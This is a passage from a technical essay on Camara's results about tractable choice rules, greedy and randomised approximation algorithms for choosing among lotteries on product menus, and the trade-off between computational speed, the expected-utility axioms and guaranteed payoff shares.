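So OPTᵢ ≥ OPTᵢ₋₁ − Δᵢ. Adding this up over all n decisions gives

OPT₀ ≤ OPTₙ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) = 2 · OPTₙ.

The last step holds because the objective starts at zero, so the gains add up to the greedy rule's final payoff. (The printed proof states the second step for every value of the random draw, but it holds only on average. The proof needs only the average.)

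Without diminishing returns, the greedy rule can earn nothing. Suppose the objective is x₁ · x₂. In the first decision, the rule values every lottery at zero because it counts the second component as zero. Given a choice between a payment on heads and one on tails, the agent may therefore pick heads. If the second list offers only a payment on tails, the agent gets 0 when it could have had 0.5 in expectation.

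### A menu on which it earns barely half

The greedy rule cannot guarantee more than half for the largest-component objective, max(x₁, …, xₙ). An example is a menu with two decisions. The first list offers two lotteries, one that pays 1 on draws below 0.51 and one that pays 1 on draws of 0.5 or more. The second list offers only a lottery that pays 1 on draws below 0.5.

An agent following the greedy rule picks the first lottery, because 0.51 is more than 0.5. The second decision then adds nothing, because the agent already gets a payment of 1 on every draw where it would pay, and the final payoff is 0.51. If the agent had picked the other lottery, the two payments would have covered every draw, for a payoff of 1. We can replace 0.51 with 0.5 + δ for any small positive δ, so the greedy rule's share of the best payoff can be as close to one half as we like.

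If the agent had taken the second decision first, it would have found the best combination. But no fixed order always works, since another menu can have the same lists in reverse. Choosing the order along the way doesn't help either, because an agent that always takes the most valuable lottery on any remaining list would still begin with the one worth 0.51.

The greedy rule loses less on this menu when the objective is the square root of the total, because a second payment on the same draws still adds some value. It earns about 72 per cent of the best payoff for that objective. On other menus it may earn a smaller share, but never less than half.

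### Where the rule comes from

Camara's greedy rule generalises an algorithm that David Johnson published in 1974 for satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible. We can see the connection in the menus that encode MAX 2-SAT for the largest-component objective, where each clause has its own slice. A lottery adds value only in slices that don't yet pay out, so the rule gives each variable the value that satisfies the most unsatisfied clauses.

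On these menus, the rule satisfies at least half of *all* the clauses, which can be more than half of the best achievable number. A clause is lost only when its last undecided variable is set to the wrong value. The opposite value would have satisfied that clause, but the greedy rule picks a value that satisfies at least as many open clauses as the opposite value would. Each step therefore satisfies at least as many clauses as it loses. For the four clauses in the earlier example, setting v₁ to "true" satisfies two, and either value of v₂ then satisfies one more, for a total of three, the maximum.

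The rule also belongs to a broader family of algorithms for submodular functions. A function that assigns a value to every set of items is submodular if an item never adds more value to a set than to any of its subsets. Here the items are the lotteries on all the lists, and the agent may take at most one from each list (a partition constraint). If the objective is the square root of the total, the expected payoff of a set of lotteries is submodular.

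Marshall Fisher, George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey proved in 1978 that a greedy algorithm achieves at least half of the best value in such problems, even if it goes through the lists in an arbitrary order. Camara's Lemma 14 gives essentially the same guarantee in a model of choice between lotteries.

### Choosing at random to guarantee 63 per cent

For the largest-component objective, an agent can do better than the greedy rule by choosing partly at random. In an appendix to the 2021 draft, Camara describes a rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e of the best payoff, or about 63 per cent, on average over the agent's random choices.

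The rule first solves an easier problem in which the agent can split each decision between several lotteries, such as 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of another. It then uses these percentages as probabilities to pick one lottery at random from each list, making each pick independently.

The easier problem has to be a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. Computers can solve such programmes in polynomial time. The programme in the appendix is not linear, because it multiplies the variable for the split by another variable that determines which decision counts in each slice. It is also no easier than the original problem. Whatever values the second set of variables takes, the agent can do just as well with a single option from each list, so the best value is the same as in the original problem.

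A standard way to repair the rule is to let the agent split a decision between options. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of decision i that goes to option j. In each slice of the draw, the agent divides one unit of credit between the options, and no option can receive more credit than its share pᵢⱼ. The agent earns each option's payment in that slice, multiplied by the option's credit. If every share is 0 or 1, the agent does best by giving all the credit to the chosen option with the largest payment, as in the original problem. If shares can be fractions, the problem becomes a linear programme whose best value is at least as high as the best payoff on the menu.

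We now bound how much the agent loses when it replaces the fractions with random choices. Suppose the options that pay 1 in some slice have shares adding up to 1, spread over n decisions. The chance that the agent picks none of them is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is below 1/e, or about 0.37, so the agent gets a payment in that slice at least 63 per cent of the time. If the shares add up to less than 1, the chance of a payment is at least 63 per cent of their sum. For payments between 0 and 1, the same argument applies to the chance of getting more than any given amount.

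Suppose the fruit shopper has ten kinds of fruit and a ten-sided die determines all the payments. For each kind, she can bet on any one of the ten faces. The best plan covers every face once and has a payoff of 1. One solution of the linear programme splits every decision equally between the faces. If she then chooses at random, each face is left uncovered with probability 0.9¹⁰, so she gets fruit about 65 per cent of the time. She would get it 75 per cent of the time with two fruits and a coin, and about 63 per cent with a hundred fruits and a hundred faces.

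She doesn't need to randomise. She can go through the decisions in order and pick the option with the highest expected payoff, assuming she will make all later choices at random with the computed probabilities. The best option is always at least as good as the average one, so her expected payoff never falls below 63 per cent of the best possible. The greedy rule instead treats later decisions as if they paid zero. In the die example, the new method leads her to bet on a different face each time and cover all ten.

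Unless P = NP, no fast (polynomial-time) rule can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e for this objective in general. Uriel Feige proved this limit in 1998 for the maximum coverage problem, in which the task is to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many points as possible. We can turn that problem into a product menu with k decisions by offering the whole collection on every list and giving each point its own slice.

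This limit relies on lists with many options. If every list has only two options and all payments are 0 or 1, the agent faces a version of the clause problem that allows clauses of any length. In 1994, Michel Goemans and David Williamson gave an algorithm that guarantees three quarters of the best result in that problem. Johan Håstad later proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee more than seven eighths unless P = NP.

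Camara proves the 63 per cent guarantee only for the largest component, but it also holds for the square root of the total. In 2011, Gruia Călinescu, Chandra Chekuri, Martin Pál and Jan Vondrák published a randomised algorithm with the same guarantee for every submodular function that never falls when items are added. The algorithm works with partition constraints, so an investor can use it on product menus.

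### Keeping the better of two answers

An agent that already has a fast rule obeying the axioms can add the greedy rule without doing worse on any menu. In the proof of Corollary 3, the agent runs both rules on the same menu and keeps the better answer, as described earlier. This combined rule guarantees half of the best payoff. If NP ⊄ P/poly, Lemma 13 implies that the old rule's guaranteed share eventually falls below half, so the combined rule does strictly better on some menu.

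The old rule can beat the greedy rule. Suppose the investor has two assets whose income depends on a single coin toss. For the first, she chooses between a risky option that pays 1 on heads and a safe option that pays 0.2 either way. The second offers only the same risky option. Her true objective is the square root of her total income, but her old rule, which satisfies the axioms, maximises the sum of the fourth roots of the two incomes.

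The greedy rule values the risky option for the first asset at 0.5 and the safe one at √0.2 (about 0.447), so it picks the risky one. The old rule is more cautious and picks the safe one. The table shows each combination's payoff under her true objective. The last two rows apply only if the second asset also has a safe option that pays 0.1.

| First asset | Second asset | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---:|
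| Risky | Risky | 0.707 |
| Safe (0.2) | Risky | 0.771 |
| Risky | Safe (0.1) | 0.683 |
| Safe (0.2) | Safe (0.1) | 0.548 |

When the second asset has no safe option, the old rule earns 0.771 and the greedy rule earns 0.707, so the investor keeps the old rule's answer. When the safe option is available, the old rule picks it and earns only 0.548. The greedy rule still picks the risky option for both assets and earns 0.707, so the investor keeps the greedy answer.

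### Which axioms the rules break

The investor who keeps the better of two answers chooses inconsistently across menus. When the second asset gets a safe option, she doesn't take it, but she switches from the safe option to the risky one for the first asset, even though her earlier combination, worth 0.771, is still available. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which an agent that picks one option and rejects another shouldn't pick the second from a different menu that also contains the first. No single ranking of the four combinations, and therefore no utility function, can explain both choices.

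Camara identifies continuity as the axiom that the greedy rule violates. The rule resembles an agent that ranks lotteries the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares two lotteries by the payoff from the first component, then breaks ties using the first two components, then the first three, and so on. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence because every comparison uses expected values.

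The dictionary ranking violates continuity. Suppose the investor can choose between a sure income of 1 from the second asset and a one-in-a-million chance of an income of 1 from the first. Under this ranking she prefers the chance, because the sure option pays nothing from the first asset. She prefers it at any probability above zero and prefers the sure income at zero, so no probability makes her indifferent.

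But the greedy rule doesn't fully match this description, because it doesn't look ahead to break ties as the dictionary ranking does. If we set δ to zero in the two-decision menu above, the two lotteries on the first list are equally good before we look ahead. The dictionary ranking would pick the one that leads to a payoff of 1, while the greedy rule may pick the one that leads to 0.5.

More importantly, Camara defines the greedy rule only for product menus, although the model also requires the agent to choose between any two complete lotteries. The 2020 draft leaves those choices to separate algorithms that it doesn't describe. If the agent used the dictionary ranking for them, it would take the one-in-a-million chance and earn a millionth of the best payoff. The guarantee of one half wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only product menus.

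A sensible agent would instead compute both payoffs and pick the higher one, which takes very little time. Its choices between pairs would then satisfy all four axioms, including continuity, and reveal its true objective, but they would conflict with its choices from product menus. When both safe options are available, the greedy investor picks the risky option for each asset, a combination worth 0.707. If she had to choose between only that combination and the one worth 0.771, she would pick the one worth 0.771. The greedy rule therefore violates continuity only if we extend it to pairs in a way that no agent interested in its payoff would choose. If we extend it by comparing payoffs, it violates consistency between menus instead.

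No utility function fits the greedy rule's choices from product menus, whichever extension we use, and we can show this without any conjecture. The rule's first choice doesn't depend on what the second list offers, at least when there are no ties. By the argument behind Proposition 1, an agent that maximises expected utility can behave this way only if the two decisions don't interact in its utility function, so its second choice can't depend on its first. But when the objective is the square root of the total, the greedy rule picks a payment on tails after a payment on heads, and vice versa.

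The randomised rule breaks a more basic assumption, that the agent always makes the same choice from the same menu. An agent that maximises expected utility can choose at random only between options it is indifferent between. The shopper with two fruits and a coin may pick heads for both on one occasion and hedge on another, although she values heads for both at 0.5 and hedging at 1. Camara calls this "an even further departure from standard rationality assumptions" than the other two rules.

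Randomness doesn't help an agent that obeys the axioms. Leonard Adleman proved that a fast program with prepared notes can replace any fast randomised program that usually answers yes-or-no questions correctly. Camara uses this theorem to show that the earlier limits on agents with notes also apply to agents that randomise.

The deterministic version of the 63 per cent rule always makes the same choice from the same menu, so it doesn't violate determinacy. It still can't satisfy all the axioms if NP ⊄ P/poly, because when only the largest component counts, fast rules that satisfy the axioms also fail on the menu with d + 2 slices. Camara's theorem doesn't identify which axiom such a rule must break.

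## Which objectives produce a gap

When the objective is the square root of total income, fast rules that obey the axioms guarantee a share of the best payoff that shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows, while the greedy rule always earns at least half. Camara combines these two results in Theorem 4. If NP ⊄ P/poly, there is an objective for which every rule that obeys the axioms and is at least weakly tractable has an approximation ratio that tends to zero, although some tractable rule has a ratio of at least one half for every number of decisions.

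An agent with such an objective may want a rule that is fast, obeys the axioms and guarantees some fixed share of the best payoff. A rule can have any two of these properties but not all three, which Camara calls a choice trilemma. The table shows the choice facing an investor who has 10,000 assets, treats them alike and cares about the square root of her total income.

| Rule | Fast | Obeys the axioms | Guaranteed share |
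|---|---|---|---:|
| Maximise the expected square root of the total | No | Yes | 100% |
| Maximise the expected sum of the square roots | Yes | Yes | 1% |
| Greedy rule | Yes | No | At least 50% |

If P ≠ NP, no other fast rule that obeys the axioms and treats the assets alike can guarantee her more than 1 per cent. We derive this figure below.

### What each condition does

Theorem 4 asserts only that at least one such objective exists. Camara, in *Research Statement*, claims the result for many objectives, and the proof supports this, because it works for every objective that meets five conditions:

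- Symmetry ensures that the menu with d + 2 slices does the same damage whichever decisions it goes on.
- Strict monotonicity gives the good lotteries some value, because even a single payment of 1 is then worth more than nothing.
- ε-sublinearity caps the joint value of n payments of 1 at a constant times n^(1 − ε), which limits the value of the bad lotteries.
- Diminishing returns allow the greedy rule to guarantee half.
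- Efficient computability keeps the greedy rule fast, since it has to evaluate every option on every list.

As printed, these conditions exclude the fruit shopper. Her objective, the largest component, is not strictly increasing, because a second unit of fruit adds nothing. But the proof needs only two consequences of strict monotonicity, that a single payment is worth more than zero and that the payoff never falls when a component rises. The largest component meets both requirements. With 100 decisions, the shopper who picks every bad lottery gets fruit in 2 of the 102 slices, when she could have had it in 101, so her share is about 2 per cent.

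We must require a single payment to be worth something. Otherwise all the good lotteries together could be worth nothing, and there would be no loss on the menu.

The largest component also has diminishing returns only in the restricted sense that the greedy proof uses, where the agent's extra amounts come from decisions it has not yet reached. Suppose the shopper has half an apple. Half a pear adds nothing to her payoff if she has no pears, but it adds 0.5 if she already has half a pear. The greedy rule never faces the second case, because it chooses each component only once. The theorem covers the largest component once we weaken strict monotonicity and diminishing returns in these ways.

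### How fast the objective may grow

Camara gives three versions of the result in Theorem 3 of the 2020 draft. Each combines a conjecture with a limit on how fast the joint value of n payments may grow.

| Conjecture | Agents covered | Colours needed | Joint value must grow more slowly than |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP ⊄ P/poly | All | Fewer than any power of n | n^(1 − ε), up to a constant |
| Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis | All | About log n | n / log n |
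| P ≠ NP | Those that treat decisions alike | 1 | n |

With k colours, the menu can use at least n/k decisions. Camara compares the value of these decisions with the joint value of all n payments, and therefore requires the joint value to grow more slowly than n/k. A stronger conjecture reduces the number of colours, which raises n/k and so allows objectives that grow faster.

For a symmetric objective, this trade is unnecessary. Only the d decisions on the menu pay anything, so we should compare the joint value of d payments, not n, with d times the value of one. If the joint value grows more slowly than the number of payments, the agent's share tends to zero as d grows. Under NP ⊄ P/poly, d grows without limit along an infinite sequence of sizes. Because the guarantee never rises with n, this is enough for the limit in the last row to hold for every agent under that conjecture.

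An example is T / ln(e + T), where T is the total. It grows too fast for the draft's versions that cover all agents, but their shares still tend slowly to zero. The menu limits the share to 29 per cent with 10,000 usable decisions and 19 per cent with a million.

Theorem 3 also omits a condition that its proof uses, the symmetry of the true objective. The objective x₁/2 + x₂/4 + x₃/8 + … is strictly increasing and never exceeds 1, however many payments arrive. It meets all three sets of conditions but has no gap, because an agent that takes the lottery with the highest average from each list is fast, obeys the axioms and earns the best possible payoff. On the menu with d + 2 slices, the good lotteries for later decisions are worth so little that picking all the bad ones is right. The 2021 draft adds symmetry to the conditions.

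Full symmetry is still more than we need. Suppose an investor sorts her assets into groups of one, two, three and so on, and her true objective is

√x₁ + √(x₂ + x₃) + √(x₄ + x₅ + x₆) + ….

Assets within each group are interchangeable, so we can place the menu inside the largest group even though this objective is not symmetric overall. With 1,275 assets there are 50 groups, and the largest has 50 assets. An investor who judges each asset separately gets at most 28 per cent of the best payoff there. With n assets, the largest group has roughly √(2n) assets, so the share of the best payoff that any fast axiom-abiding rule can guarantee still falls towards zero as n grows, while the greedy rule guarantees half.

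### Seven objectives

The table applies the conditions to seven objectives, writing T for the total of all components. "NP-hard" refers to exact maximisation on product menus.

| True objective | Exact maximisation | Conditions it fails | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Fast | ε-sublinearity | No gap |
| √T | NP-hard | None | Theorem gives a gap |
| ln(1 + T) | NP-hard | None | Theorem gives a gap |
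| Largest component | NP-hard | Strict monotonicity, diminishing returns | Theorem gives a gap once we weaken both conditions |
| T + √T | NP-hard | ε-sublinearity | Theorem is silent |
| T² | NP-hard | ε-sublinearity, diminishing returns | Theorem is silent |
| √(x₁ + x₂) + √(x₃ + x₄) + … | Fast | Symmetry, ε-sublinearity | No gap |

The total and the sum over pairs have no gap because an agent can maximise them quickly, one asset or one pair at a time. The agent then gets the full payoff while obeying the axioms, so violating the axioms can't help. The 2020 draft also lists a version with overlapping pairs, √(x₁ + x₂) + √(x₂ + x₃) + …, which is also quick to maximise because the agent can plan each asset conditional on the next one.

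Failing a condition does not by itself exclude a gap. The conditions are sufficient for one, but Camara doesn't claim that they are necessary.

### Total income plus its square root

The objective T + √T has diminishing returns, so the greedy rule guarantees an investor at least half the optimal value. But d payments of 1 are together worth d + √d, which grows in proportion to d, so the objective is not ε-sublinear.

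On the menu with d + 2 slices, picking all the bad lotteries earns 2(d + √d)/(d + 2), while picking all the good ones earns 2d/(d + 2). For 100 decisions, these payoffs are about 2.16 and 1.96. The bad lotteries are now the better choice, and no mixture does better. An investor who judges each asset separately picks the best combination on the menu.

This proves only that she does well on one menu, whereas the approximation ratio depends on her worst. We can find a worse menu by cutting every payment from 1 to 1/d. All the bad lotteries together then pay a total of 1 in two slices, which is worth 2 in each. All the good ones pay 1/d in d slices, which is worth 1/d + 1/√d in each. The investor still picks the bad lotteries if she weakly prefers 1/d to nothing, and her share is at most

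4 / (1 + √d).

This is 36 per cent for 100 decisions and 4 per cent for 10,000. (If she prefers nothing to 1/d, we make the bad lotteries pay zero, as before.) The loss appears because the square root dominates when totals are small. At a total of 0.01, for example, the square root is 0.1, ten times the total. The objective T + √T therefore produces a gap that grows without limit, although Theorem 4's conditions don't cover it.

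The same reasoning settles the question for every increasing concave function of total income that is quick to compute and starts at zero. This criterion is an inference from Camara's menu and does not appear in either draft. What matters is the function's slope, or the value of a little more income:

- If the slope falls to zero as income grows, payments of 1 produce a vanishing share, as for ln(1 + T).
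- If the slope is infinite at zero, payments of 1/d do so, as for T + √T.
- If the slope starts at a finite s and never falls below some positive r, an income of z is always worth between rz and sz. Picking the highest average from each list then guarantees a share of at least r/s, so the gap is at most s/r.

The slope of the function 0.99z + 0.01z/(1 + z), from an earlier section, falls only from 1 to 0.99 as z grows. Maximising the function is NP-hard, but the gap is at most about 1.01. Hardness alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent loses by obeying the axioms.

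### The squared total

For T², the two lotteries switch roles. Suppose each decision's own slice is slightly wider than the common slice. A fast agent that obeys the axioms, treats its decisions alike and likes payments then picks the separate payment every time. It earns about n times the width of a slice, while picking the common slice every time would have earned n² times that width, so its share is about 1/n.

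The greedy rule fails in the same way. At the first decision, nothing pays in the common slice yet, so the separate payment looks better. The same is true at every later decision. Both the greedy rule and the axiom-abiding rules therefore have vanishing shares.

A rule that breaks the axioms in some other way might do better. On this menu, a program could check what happens if every decision uses the common slice. But neither draft gives a fast rule that guarantees a fixed share of the best payoff for T² on every menu. An agent that picks the lottery with the highest expected square from each list guarantees at least 1/n of the best payoff, so the gap is between 1 and about n.

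### The size of the gap

For the square root of the total, the menu with n + 2 slices limits the best share under the axioms to 2√n/(n + 1). Here and in the rest of this section, we assume that P ≠ NP and that the axiom-abiding agent treats its decisions alike. Since the greedy rule guarantees at least half, the gap is at least

(1/2) ÷ (2√n/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(4√n),

which is slightly more than √n/4. If we make the common stretch only slightly wider than one slice, the limit on the share falls to 1/√n and the lower bound on the gap doubles to √n/2.

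The gap can't be much larger than this, because an investor who maximises the expected sum of square roots guarantees herself 1/√n:

1. The square root of a total never exceeds the sum of the square roots, so the best payoff is at most the highest expected sum on the menu.
2. Her rule picks a combination with that highest expected sum.
3. The sum of n square roots is at most √n times the square root of the total, so her payoff is at least 1/√n of the sum.

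This gives the 1 per cent figure for 10,000 assets in the first table. No rule can earn more than 100 per cent, so the gap is between √n/2 and √n.

The argument extends to any increasing concave function f of the total with f(0) = 0. The best share that the agent can guarantee is the lowest value of

f(na) / (n · f(a))

over all payment sizes a up to 1. For T + √T, the lowest values occur at tiny payments and approach 1/√n, the same as for the square root alone. For ln(1 + T), the lowest value occurs at a payment of 1. The largest component is not a function of the total, but similar reasoning gives a best share of 1/n.

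| True objective | Best share under the axioms | Gap for 100 decisions | Gap for 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| √T | 1/√n | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 |
| T + √T | 1/√n | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 |
| ln(1 + T) | ln(1 + n) / (n ln 2) | 7.5 to 15 | 376 to 753 |
| Largest component | 1/n | 63 to 100 | 6,300 to 10,000 |

The lower figures are based on the greedy rule's guarantee of half, except in the last row, where the deterministic version of the 63 per cent rule guarantees more. No fast rule can guarantee a larger fixed share for the largest component, so the gap for that objective is close to 0.63n when n is large.

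An agent can narrow the gap a little by grouping its decisions into brackets. If the investor with 10,000 assets sorts them into brackets of ten and maximises the sum of the square roots of her income from each bracket, her guarantee rises from 1 per cent to 1/√1,000, or about 3.2 per cent. With n assets, brackets of about log n assets improve the guarantee by a factor of about √(log n), which is small compared with √n.

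A large ratio can go with a small absolute loss. The fruit shopper's payoff never exceeds 1, so she can never lose more than 1. But Camara claims in the 2020 draft that for the insurer, whose objective is logarithmic, the absolute advantage of breaking the axioms also grows without limit.

We can see this with the square root. Suppose 10,000 assets are divided into a hundred groups of a hundred, and the good lotteries within each group all pay in the same slice. The bad lotteries all pay in one further slice, which is slightly wider than the others. If the investor picks the good lotteries, she gets a total of 100 in almost every slice, and her payoff is about 9.9. If she judges each asset separately, she picks the bad lotteries and gets 10,000 about 1 per cent of the time, so her payoff is about 1. Her share is 10 per cent, higher than on the worst menu, but she loses almost 9 units of payoff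 instead of less than 1.

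## How far the result depends on its assumptions

An investor with 10,000 assets wants to maximize the square root of her total income. Judging each asset separately guarantees her only 1 per cent of the best payoff, while the greedy rule guarantees at least half. Both figures are for her worst menu, and the argument for a gap depends on the assumption that her rule must cover every product menu, including those she will never meet.

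### Algorithms that are only sometimes slow

A rule counts as tractable in Camara's model only if it is fast on every menu. One could object that an agent doesn't need this. P ≠ NP rules out a fast program that solves every instance of a hard problem, but not one that solves almost all of them quickly.

Camara replies with the algorithm mentioned earlier, which takes a minute on 99 per cent of inputs and a year on the rest. Cutting it off after a minute gives a tractable rule, because the agent always finishes on time, but the rule no longer obeys the axioms. When a menu has only two lotteries, the agent has time to compare the payoffs, so its choices reveal its true objective as its utility function. A single suboptimal choice from a product menu is inconsistent with those choices.

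Camara concludes that anyone who finds the cut-off rule sensible should relax the definition of rationality rather than the definition of tractability. The 2020 draft says that maximising on most menus seems reasonable, but it keeps the strict definition of rationality because that is the one under evaluation.

The reply is correct, but it also shows how strict the definition is. An agent that makes one mistake in a trillion menus breaks the axioms, just as the greedy rule does. We therefore can't infer from the trilemma how often a sensible agent has to break them.

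### When the agent knows which menus are likely

The approximation ratio also depends on the worst menu, which may be rare. Corollary 3 partly addresses this. The rule that keeps the better of two answers earns at least as much as the agent's old rule on every menu, and therefore on average, however often each menu occurs.

The average gain can be tiny. Suppose an investor with 100 decisions faces the menu with 102 slices 1 per cent of the time. The best combination on that menu earns 0.990. On every other menu, judging each asset separately is optimal and also earns 0.990. If she always judges assets separately, her average payoff is 0.982, which is 99.2 per cent of the best possible average.

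But the gain can be large even if the agent knows the distribution of menus and chooses its utility function to suit it. The following example extends Camara's menu and does not appear in either draft. An investor has 10,000 assets. Each menu uses 100 of them, picked at random, and the rest pay nothing. The list for each of those 100 assets contains the good lottery, the bad lottery and a lottery that always pays zero.

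If the investor judges each asset separately, she picks the bad lottery where she prefers 1 to 0 and the zero lottery where she prefers 0 to 1. Either way, she gets at most 19.8 per cent of the best payoff if, as before, we assume the worst when she is indifferent. Sorting her assets into brackets of ten hardly helps, because two of the 100 assets in use rarely share a bracket. With brackets, she picks about four good lotteries on average and gets about 24 per cent of the best payoff. The greedy rule finds the best combination every time.

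If the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis is true, the same happens to every fast agent that obeys the axioms. Interactions between its decisions are then so sparse that few of the decisions in use interact. If each menu uses √n of the n assets, the agent's average share tends to zero as n grows.

If the axioms applied only to the menus this investor actually faces, she could maximise her true objective and lose nothing, because the best combination from each menu is easy to work out.

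### Restricting the range of menus

Camara requires a choice rule to cover all menus of two lotteries and all product menus, although product menus with two options on each list are enough for the proofs. Adding other menus, such as those with budgets, can only make a given utility function harder to maximise, but removing menus can make it easier. Without product menus, for example, the investor only has to compare pairs of portfolios, which she can do quickly.

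In the 2020 draft, Camara replies that anyone who shows that maximising is easy on a smaller range of menus must also argue that evolution would favour maximising on those menus over others. This is a fair demand, but some restrictions are natural enough to consider even without that argument.

The 2020 draft leaves open the case where the number of possible states of the world is limited. Maximising is still hard in this case if utility is the square root of total income, even with a single coin toss. Suppose each asset pays a fixed amount, and the investor decides only whether it pays on heads or on tails. Her two possible totals always add up to the same sum, and she does best by making them as equal as possible. Doing this would solve partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

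The gap can't grow without limit if every state has a probability of at least some fixed p > 0. An investor who maximises her expected total obeys the axioms and needs very little time. Let μ be the highest expected total on the menu. The square root is concave, so no combination is worth more than √μ. Her choice is worth at least √(pμ), which is the payoff if all her income arrives in a single state of probability p. She therefore gets at least √p times the best payoff, however many assets she has. With ten equally likely states, this is about 32 per cent of the best payoff, so the gap is at most 3.2.

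The coin-toss problem is also hard only if the payments have many digits. If each of 300 assets pays a whole number of cents, up to one euro, there are at most 30,001 possible totals on heads. A program can go through the assets one by one and record the possible totals in fewer than 20 million steps.

Another natural restriction is that the assets pay off independently. Their chance variations then tend to cancel out. If each payment is between 0 and 1, the investor who maximises her expected total gets at least 1 − 1/(2μ) of the best payoff, which is at least 99 per cent when μ is 50. These bounds are inferences from the model, not results in Camara's drafts. They suggest that large losses occur only when gains arrive together in unlikely states, or are so small or rare that the investor can expect very little in total.

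### How the menu is described

Camara requires plain lists, which excludes puzzles like the holding company's offer. The theorems hold for any description of product menus that meets this requirement, but whether a given search counts as tractable can still depend on what the lists contain. All lotteries in Camara's model depend on one random draw, so a lottery's description must state what it pays in each interval of that draw. Thirty independent coin tosses have about a billion joint results, so a menu with thirty independent assets needs more than a billion entries. If each asset comes with two options, there are also about a billion combinations to check. The time limit grows with the length of the description, so checking them all counts as tractable.

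If the menu instead stated the odds for each asset separately, it would fit on a page, and the same search would count as intractable. Camara's hardness results therefore concern menus in which many assets depend on relatively few shared events, such as a recession or a change in interest rates. This seems realistic for investors, but less so for someone whose risks are mostly unrelated.

### A few hundred decisions

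Tractability concerns how running time grows, so it doesn't restrict choices from any finite set of menus. Camara's example is a lookup table that stores the best lottery for every menu in the set.

Nobody could build such a table for 300 decisions. Suppose each decision has two options, the draw has ten equal slices and every payment is 0 or 1. A menu then contains 6,000 payments, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible menus, a number with more than 1,800 digits. The table counts as tractable only because the definition does not depend on the length of the program.

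Camara uses a definition that ignores such limits because we then don't have to know how quickly the agent thinks or say how many decisions it faces in its lifetime. But with this definition, nothing strictly follows for any fixed number of decisions. Even if P ≠ NP, some program might maximise the investor's true objective within a second for 300 assets and become slow only for much larger numbers of assets.

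At 300 decisions, the greedy rule guarantees half of the best payoff, while judging each asset separately guarantees only 1/√300 of it, or 5.8 per cent. Neither result depends on a conjecture. The conjectures give a reason to think that no other rule that satisfies the axioms can match the greedy rule's guarantee as the number of decisions grows.

The table shows how well an investor can do by grouping 300 assets, each with two options, into equal brackets and checking every combination within each bracket. She maximises the sum of the square roots of her income from each bracket, so she obeys the axioms.

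| Brackets | Assets in each | Combinations to check | Guaranteed share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 | 600 | 5.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 30,720 | 18.3% |
| 15 | 20 | 16 million | 25.8% |
| 10 | 30 | 11 billion | 31.6% |
| 4 | 75 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 100% |

A computer that checks a billion combinations per second takes 11 seconds for ten brackets. For four brackets, which match the greedy rule's guarantee, it takes almost five million years. The greedy rule evaluates only 600 lotteries.

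An investor with 300 assets and a fast computer therefore loses less by obeying the axioms than the theorem might suggest. She can guarantee about 32 per cent instead of 50, and a better search method might allow larger brackets. With 10,000 assets, however, brackets of thirty guarantee only about 5.5 per cent.

### People and Turing machines

Camara models the agent as a Turing machine, but the hardness results don't require people to think like computers. If someone could always pick the best lottery from product menus of any size, we could translate logical formulas into menus, show them to her and read the solutions off her choices, however her brain made those choices. Camara needs to assume only that people with access to a computer can't efficiently solve problems that seem fundamentally hard.

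Quantum computers may be an exception to the idea that Turing machines can efficiently simulate any physical process. In the 2020 draft, Camara considers it much less likely that quantum computers can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, and expects the same results to hold under a suitable quantum version of the conjectures.

Bossaerts and colleagues reject the defence economists often give for demanding models, that people only behave *as if* they maximised expected utility. If someone's choices agree with a model that requires solving an intractable problem, she has solved that problem, however she arrived at her choices.

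Camara models a person as a Turing machine, which can compute more than an unaided person can. This strengthens the negative half of the result, because if no computer can follow a rule, an unaided person can't either. It weakens the positive half, because a person may be unable to follow a rule that a computer can. With 300 decisions and 302 slices, for example, the greedy rule has to compute about 181,000 square roots. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second, but nobody could do it in their head while shopping. Camara points out that most people and firms can use computers for their decisions. For those who don't, the result shows that obeying the axioms limits how well they can do, but not that they have a better alternative.

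### Why other work on consumers reaches different conclusions

In the classical theory of the consumer, requiring tractability rules out almost nothing. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that the consumer could, in strongly polynomial time, maximise the utility function that explains her purchases. In strongly polynomial time, the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many numbers the problem contains, not on how many digits they have. The 2011 conference version concludes that making rational choices can be easier than maximising a given utility function.

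This is possible because a finite record usually fits many utility functions, and the analyst can pick one that is easy to maximise. A grant abstract on Grantome calls this an empirical view of economic models, in which a model only has to explain observed behaviour, so worst-case complexity "is no longer the relevant concept".

Something similar holds in Camara's model. Suppose we observe an investor who always maximises the expected square root of her total income, but never see her choose among more than 100 assets. Her choices also fit the function

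√(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀) + x₁₀₁ + x₁₀₂ + …,

which counts as tractable, as we saw when defining the gap. No finite experiment could therefore show that her choices are intractable. Camara gets a different result by considering the whole choice rule, which must fit a single utility function on menus of every size.

This also limits the argument against "as if" models. An agent whose choices agreed with an intractable model on every menu would be solving an intractable problem, but a finite number of choices that agree with that model may also agree with an easy one.

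*The complexity of the consumer problem* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2021) comes closer to Camara's conclusion. It considers a consumer with a limited income who wants electronic products that together let her make calls, send emails, play music and so on. Each product has a price and some of these features. Deciding whether she can afford every feature is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard and a program can check a proposed solution quickly. The problem would be easy without the budget, because she could buy every product.

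Gilboa and colleagues treat the utility function as part of the input, so their result applies to methods that must work for every consumer. A particular consumer may have a function that is easy to maximise, such as one that counts only the first product, and evolution might have equipped her to maximise it. They reply that her function changes whenever new products appear. Camara doesn't need this reply, because the objective stays fixed and only the menu varies. If NP ⊄ P/poly, maximising an objective such as the square root of the total is hard even for an agent with notes prepared for that objective.

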